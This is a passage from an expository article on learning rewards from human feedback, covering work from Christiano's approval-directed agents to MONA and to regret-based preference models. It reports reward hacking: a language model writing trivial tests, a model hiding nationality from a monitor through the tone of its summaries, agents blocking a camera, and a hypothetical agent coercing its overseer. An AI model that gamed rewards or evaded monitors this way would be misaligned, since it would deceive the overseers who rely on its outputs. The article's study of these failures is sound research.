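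Christiano claimed that approval was robust because even a vague understanding of people is enough to predict that they would not approve of being killed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, doubted this. By Christiano's account, Yudkowsky objected that an agent might conclude from its data that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, get the definition of utility slightly wrong, and then do something irreversible. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction about a human, and that the question was how hard it would be for the agent to notice this. Ryan Carey suggested that the claim might hold when an agent considers actions similar to those people take, but not when it searches widely for the highest-scoring action. The disagreement is therefore partly about how far the agent searches beyond familiar behaviour, which the essay's definition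 does not specify.

### Learning approval from examples

The essay also describes an agent that has no definition of approval and must learn it from examples. Hugh can rate any action at any time, including past actions. The agent fits a model to these ratings and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Christiano called the idea promising but would not have used it where the stakes were high.

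At first he also doubted that anyone could produce an approval-directed agent by searching through possible programs and testing their behaviour, without much understanding of how they worked. He later said that such a search, or gradient descent (the usual way of training neural networks), could probably do it. In *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, he argued that safety researchers should rely on reinforcement learning and assume only that they can train systems to do well on tasks they can give feedback on.

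Christiano's later, more concrete proposal starts from a reinforcement learning algorithm. The system usually carries out the action the algorithm proposes, but occasionally it instead sends a description of the action to a human operator, who scores the action from −1 to 1 with the help of other approval-directed agents. The algorithm learns to propose actions that would score well if the operator reviewed them. Christiano stressed that someone could already write this code, though he expected it to perform poorly in most domains. One difficulty is that the agent must explain its actions. It is much easier to train a drone to fly well than to train it to explain why a particular motor command was right.

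Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, kept the idea of learning from a small sample of judgements but changed what people judge and what the agent maximises:

| Version | What the person judges | Form of the judgement | What the agent maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval learned from examples | A single action | A rating | The predicted rating of the current action |
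| Approval with reinforcement learning | A description of a proposed action | A score from −1 to 1 | The expected score of the current action |
| Reward model, 2017 | Two clips of past behaviour | Which is better, if either | The sum of predicted rewards over time |

The bridge example shows why a single comparison is not enough, because it records which clip is better but not by how much. The 2017 reward model estimates the size of the difference from many comparisons, using the assumption, also made by Wilson and colleagues, that people choose less consistently when two clips are similarly good.

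The last column matters more for safety. Because the 2017 agent adds up future rewards, it can discover a strategy that no human would have thought of, or a sequence of steps that exploits errors in the reward model.

### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested what happens when an agent does not add up future rewards. They cited Christiano's essay as having a similar aim. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the agent chooses

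$$a = \arg\max_a\ \big[r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\big],$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The foresight comes from the overseer. The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means exploiting a misspecified reward, and it is multi-step when it needs at least two steps that would not be enough on their own.

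In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had learned to write one trivial test ten times. When asked for code to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times.

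In the second test, a model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. Ordinary training exceeded this in five runs, while a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. The model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

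The monitor may have mattered less than this suggests. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the ordinary model was rewarded for mentioning nationality but still hid it. They suspected that the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The third test, Camera Dropbox, used a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects the first box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block it, but MONA agents did not. However, the researchers calculated the approval from a policy that already behaved as intended, which is far better guidance than a real overseer could give.

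MONA depends on the overseer judging a plan without seeing its result. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The trained model then learned to influence that copy, and nationality affected the decisions again. This is a reason for caution about having people judge clips of past behaviour, because they see at least some of the consequences.

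MONA also can't prevent reward hacking that takes only one step, such as writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. And it gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for 2025 systems, for which they thought better monitoring was enough.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the ideal approval with a learned one. In the original released data, ordinary reinforcement learning hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases, while MONA never did and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath's best agent with learned approval never hacked the reward either, but behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million originally, and ran most configurations only once. An agent that mostly fails at its task has little chance to hack the reward,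 so these results don't show whether learned approval is safe.

### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

Christiano's essay was about agents that did not exist yet. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June 2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues tried to connect such concerns to ordinary machine learning. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and argued that discussing them did not require extreme scenarios about superintelligence. Google's announcement of the paper, *Bringing precision to AI safety* (2016), described the problems as minor at the time but important for future systems.

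The paper sets out five problems, using an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking:** it covers up a mess so that it no longer sees it.
- **Scalable oversight:** it should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and it can't ask people about every object.
- **Safe exploration:** it tries out mopping methods and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
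- **Distributional shift:** it uses methods learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

Amodei and colleagues argued that reward hacking has general causes and isn't just a result of careless mistakes. One cause is that an agent can't observe its goal directly. A cleaning robot's designers want a clean office, but they can only reward the robot for what its sensors report, so it could earn the maximum reward by closing its eyes. Another cause is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable when people use it as a target. A robot normally uses more bleach when it cleans more, but if its reward depends on how much bleach it uses, it may pour the bleach down the drain.

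Rewards based on human judgement also have weaknesses. Amodei and colleagues warned that a learned reward function may give absurdly high values to some unusual inputs, which an agent could seek out. They also noted that if a person supplies the reward, a sufficiently capable agent may have an incentive to coerce or harm that person to get more of it.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) suggested many partial defences against reward hacking. Designers could cap the reward, which discourages unlikely strategies with enormous payoffs but doesn't stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing mess. They could combine several rewards, although the agent may find a behaviour that exploits all of them. They could also train a reward function in advance and then freeze it so that the agent can't influence it, but then nobody can correct it when the agent finds a flaw. In 2017,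 Christiano and colleagues kept collecting human comparisons during training instead of freezing the reward function.

### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the problem of getting good behaviour from a system when its designer can only rarely use the best measure of that behaviour. For the cleaning robot, the best measure might be how satisfied its user would be after inspecting the office for several hours. Nobody can do that for every training run, so designers use quicker measures, such as whether any dirt is visible.

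Amodei and colleagues proposed studying scalable oversight through semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps or runs, though all of them count towards its performance. In the active version, the agent chooses when to see the reward. Learning only from the runs with a visible reward is the simplest approach, but it is very slow. The agent could instead train a model to predict the missing rewards. It could also use the unlabelled runs to learn how the environment works, since they still show which state follows each action.

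The agent might also discover measures that are easier to obtain. The cleaning robot could learn that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a detailed inspection, and later that visible dirt predicts the answer. Amodei and colleagues expected that such a robot would not hide a mess under the rug, because that would make the user's reaction a worse guide to the real reward. This depends on the occasional detailed inspection finding the mess, because a robot whose inspector never looks under the rug learns that hiding the mess works.

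"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) suggested starting with simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, in which the agent would see its reward in a random 10% of runs. Atari games would come next, and the agent might ask how many points it got when a particular enemy ship blew up. After that, people could supply the rewards themselves, perhaps for robot locomotion. Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote both this paper and the 2017 one, which used Atari games and simulated robots. The 2016 proposal assumed that someone could state the true reward as a number when the agent asked, whereas the 2017 method only needed people to compare clips of the agent's behaviour.

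### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Also in June 2016, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) described learning a person's goals as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is, so the human has a reason to teach. Suppose that a staple is worth 0.51 to the human and a paperclip 0.49. The human can make two items, after which the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Working alone, the human would make two staples, and a robot that treated this as an expert demonstration would make 90 more, worth 45.9. Making one of each loses the human 0.02 but can signal that the two items are worth nearly the same, and the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the human demonstrates a task by performing it as well as possible, but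 in this example a slightly worse performance leads to a better result. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their 2017 method could be seen as an instance of this game in which the human can act only by stating preferences.

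## What the 2017 paper took over and what it changed

Christiano and colleagues gave scrambling an egg as an example of a task whose reward is hard to write. Like TAMER, their method was meant for tasks that people can judge but not necessarily demonstrate. It had to work with non-expert judges and use little of their time, because deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network as the policy, can need thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to watch in full.

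### How the method works

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the sum of predicted rewards.
2. A person compares pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The person answers that one is better, that they are equally good, or that it is too hard to tell.
3. The reward model, a separate neural network, learns to predict the answers.

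The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects the rewards to the answers. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the predicted rewards of two clips, each summed over the clip's steps, then

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}.$$

If the sums are 2 and 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer the first clip 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the answers people gave as probable as possible. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the algorithm discards "can't tell" answers.

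Under the formula, a wrong answer is almost impossible when one clip is much better, so one careless click could distort the reward model badly. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. The 73% then becomes 0.9 × 73% + 5%, or about 71%, and no prediction can exceed 95%. Akrour and colleagues had instead assumed in 2013 that judges stop making mistakes once the difference is large enough.

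Adding the same constant to the reward of every step changes none of these predictions, because it raises both sums equally. But it can change what the agent learns if a run can end early, which is why generous praise made Knox and Stone's Mountain Car agents learn the wrong behavior. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings, so a run continued even after a robot fell over. They said they did this because early endings would have given the agent information about the task, but the change also avoids the problem Knox and Stone's agents had.

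Christiano et al. trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of people's answers, and averaged the models' outputs to get the reward. To choose which pairs of clips to show people, the algorithm drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and picked those on which the three models disagreed most.

### Debts to earlier work

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm follows "the same basic approach" as APRIL and *Programming by Feedback*, and that their way of asking questions closely follows Wilson and colleagues. They considered TAMER's algorithm less similar, although it too learns a model of human feedback. They claimed scale as their main contribution.

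| | TAMER | APRIL | Wilson and colleagues | 2017 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge rates | Single actions as they happen | A new trajectory against the best so far | Two clips from the same state | Two clips, usually from different states |
| Who judges | Human trainers | A program | A program | Contractors, the authors or a program |
| What the algorithm learns | A prediction of the trainer's next signal | A linear score for trajectories | A distribution over policies | Neural reward models |
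| How it finds a policy | Takes the action with the highest prediction | Tries out many policies and scores them | Picks the most probable of its sampled policies | Deep reinforcement learning on the predicted reward |
| Tasks | Tetris, Mountain Car | Mountain Car, cancer drug dosing | Mountain Car, pole balancing, Acrobot, bicycle | Eight simulated robotics tasks, seven Atari games |

The physical tasks in Akrour's work had about four degrees of freedom, while some of the 2017 robots had dozens. The Atari agents saw only the screen, with the score blacked out. No one chose in advance which features the reward would depend on.

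The clips in the 2017 paper usually started from different states, unlike those of Wilson and colleagues. This made the answers harder to interpret, because a clip could look better only by starting from a better position.

Christiano and colleagues used short clips to keep the human time manageable. They collected about 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues with less than 10 times the human time, so each comparison took less than a tenth as long. Contractors usually answered in three to five seconds. Shorter clips wouldn't have saved much time, because people need a moment to understand what they are looking at. Above a certain clip length, the time per answer grew in proportion to the length, and they tried to use the shortest clips in that range. When they replaced clips with single frames in the robotics tasks, the same number of comparisons gave much worse results.

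Christiano et al. estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of human time and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. They concluded that reducing that time further would bring diminishing returns.

### Results

In the robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward, training with 700 human comparisons came close to training on the true reward. Human comparisons ranged from half as useful as those from a simulated expert to equally useful, depending on the task. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the reward model was easier to learn from because it rewarded behaviour that usually leads to reward.

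With 5,500 human comparisons, the Atari agents improved at most games but often fell short of agents trained on the game's score. In Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the score. An agent that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learns little from the score, but people also rewarded the agent for getting closer to overtaking.

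These tests had a known reward, which allowed an objective comparison, but they needed human judgement less than most tasks would. The contractors received written instructions for each test. For the hopping robot, the instructions were to prefer the clip in which it moved further to the right and to use its height to break ties. Someone who can write that instruction can probably write a reward. Each result with human feedback came from a single run, and one of the authors did the judging in two of the eight robotics tasks.

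The backflip is better evidence that the method can handle a reward that is hard to write. The hopping robot learned to do one backflip after another, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. A simulated two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300 comparisons. The authors judged the clips for all three and assessed the final behaviour by eye, so these results don't show how well other people could have taught the same behaviours.

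### When the reward model is wrong

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered, with simulated experts giving the feedback. In one version, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and its extremely long rallies repeated the same sequence of shots.

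The early comparisons covered only the situations that an untrained agent reaches. As the agent improved, it reached new ones, where the reward model's predictions were unreliable. Comparisons made during training use clips of the agent's current behaviour. If the agent starts to exploit an error in the reward model, clips of that behaviour soon reach the judge, whose answers can correct the model. This only works if the judge can recognise the fault in a clip. Nobody can tell from a 1.7-second clip that a rally will never end, although the judge should still prefer a clip in which the agent scores.

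Active query selection, which chose the pairs on which the reward models disagreed, worked worse than random selection in some tasks. Christiano and colleagues called this disagreement a crude measure of uncertainty and would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be, as APRIL does.

Bakshi and Bose (2026) found in *Goodhart in the Planner* that disagreement can mislead because models trained on the same answers share their mistakes. In their experiments, the disagreement among five models understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8.

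The experiments used simulated robots that plan by searching. At every step, the planner generated 256 short sequences of actions close to what a policy copied from demonstrations would do, then favoured those that a learned reward model rated highest. In a drawer-opening task, the copied policy alone succeeded in all ten runs. With a reward model trained on 300 comparisons made by one author, a planner that strongly favoured the top-rated sequences failed in all 20 runs. In one recorded run, the arm pulled at the air about 10 cm in front of the handle.

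This reward model had correctly predicted 97% of the held-out human answers. The problem seems to have come from 55 pairs that the judge couldn't tell apart. When Bakshi and Bose ranked all 300 pairs by the true reward, the planner opened the drawer in six of ten runs, but when they ranked only the other 245, it never did. A planner chooses among very similar options, so it depends on the comparisons that people find hardest.

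In another test with 500 simulated answers, the planner scored 504 when all the comparisons came from data collected beforehand, and 834 when half of them were about its own behaviour. This large improvement agrees with the Pong result, but the copied policy scored 898 without any planning. The size of the effect may also be different for a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

### Do people prefer the clip with more reward?

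The Bradley-Terry formula, as Christiano and colleagues used it, assumes that people compare the rewards collected during each clip. This assumption is less plausible for clips than for the whole trajectories in Akrour's work, because a clip can end before the consequences are visible. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall and the other shows a car getting scraped as it avoids a crash. Most people would prefer the second clip because they expect the first car to crash, even though only the second car has hit anything so far.

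This example comes from Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. Knox, who had developed TAMER with Stone, proposed with these colleagues that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results,

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(R + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big),$$

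where $R$ is the reward collected during the clip and $V^*(s)$ is the most reward that an agent could still collect from state $s$. Suppose each step costs 1 and the agent is five steps from its goal, so $V^*$ is −5. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, which leaves three, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In another it takes two steps away, which leaves seven, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the 2017 formula predicts that people will be indifferent.

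Knox and colleagues also proved that, with unlimited data, preferences based on regret are enough to identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. Preferences based on summed reward are not always enough. For example, if a task ends at the goal, a reward of −1 per step makes the agent hurry there and +1 makes it stay away, but when preferences depend on summed reward, both predict the same preferences between clips of equal length.

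Knox and colleagues tested the two models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people recruited online. Each person first learned the rules of a delivery game, in which a van moves around a grid, earns $50 for reaching its destination and loses $50 for hitting a sheep. The researchers then measured how well each model predicted the preferences, using a loss that is 0.69 for guessing and lower for better predictions. The loss was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. When they used the preferences to train agents, the regret model produced near-optimal performance more often with fewer than about 100 preferences, and both models always produced it with about 180 or more. However, without a second batch of data, collected specifically to improve the summed-reward model's results, agents trained with that model did worse than acting at random.

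*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why the 2017 method worked even if people judge by regret. In that case the reward model learns the optimal advantage, which is how much worse each action is than the best one available. This is zero for the best action in every state and negative for the others, so an agent that maximises the sum will still choose the best actions. It will also learn quickly, because each mistake immediately lowers its reward. The agent could even ignore the sum and take the action with the highest value in each state, as TAMER does.

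This explanation can't account for the 2017 results with simulated experts, which did judge by summed reward. It also holds exactly only if the reward model has no errors. If the learned values are slightly too high, the agent may be able to build up a positive total by going in a loop, and it will then never finish. If they are too low, it will end the run as soon as it can. Knox and colleagues compared the two ways of using the learned values in 1,080 runs on small grids, with simulated judges. Performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the highest total for any loop correctly predicted which way would do better. Because of this problem, they warned against relying on the summed-reward model.

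The wording of the question can also affect how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to steer people towards one model or the other in the delivery game:

- **Showing the numbers:** displaying each clip's summed reward or regret moved people's answers towards the number they saw. Each group had about 40 people.
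- **Training:** teaching people to calculate either quantity also worked, with 10 people in each group. When they then judged a different game, only the training in summed reward still had a significant effect on their answers.
- **Changing the question:** asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly towards summed reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. These groups had nine people each.

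In the experiment with a second game, untrained people still followed regret more closely than trained people followed summed reward. The contractors in 2017 were similarly steered toward summed reward by the instruction "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip," so their answers may have fitted the summed-reward model better than those of Knox's subjects did.

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) objected in *SP3O* that people often don't know the best possible behaviour and so can't judge how far a clip falls short of it. They assumed instead that a judge adds up the reward in the clip and estimates how well the policy shown would do from where the clip ends. This also explains why people prefer an agent that is approaching its goal. The objection is reasonable, but Knox and colleagues had partly anticipated it. They designed the delivery game so that bad moves were easy to spot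 and the best ones hard to find, and regret still predicted people's answers better than summed reward did.

Another response is to compare whole trajectories again. Regret and summed reward rank two trajectories the same way if both start in the same state and run to the end of the task, and if actions have predictable results. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, used whole trajectories partly to avoid the disagreement between the models. They also started from a reward written by a person and used comparisons to correct it. In a traffic simulation, the written reward for high average speed led self-driving cars to block a motorway's entrance so that nobody else could join. Across four such tasks, their method did at least as well as a version of the 2017 method that learned the reward from scratch, and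 it usually needed fewer comparisons. The 2017 method was also unstable in some tasks, sometimes getting worse as it received more answers. All the judges were simulated, so the experiments don't show whether people can reliably compare such long trajectories, which lasted 5,760 steps in one task.

### Later judgements of its novelty

Later authors disagree somewhat about which earlier work the 2017 paper most resembles. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the field, treats the 2017 paper as the primary reference and describes it as introducing the method. Its early history names TAMER as one of the first similar approaches and mentions COACH before moving on to 2017. Christiano and colleagues described APRIL and *Programming by Feedback* as closer to their own work than TAMER.

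Researchers who work on preferences tend to be more restrained. Knox and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Christiano and colleagues had popularised the algorithm, which allows that others invented it earlier. Assmus and colleagues list Wilson's paper alongside the 2017 one as work on comparing clips. Eyke Hüllermeier, who helped found preference-based reinforcement learning, co-wrote *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). The survey cites both the 2017 paper and the preference-based policy iteration that Hüllermeier and colleagues published in 2011.
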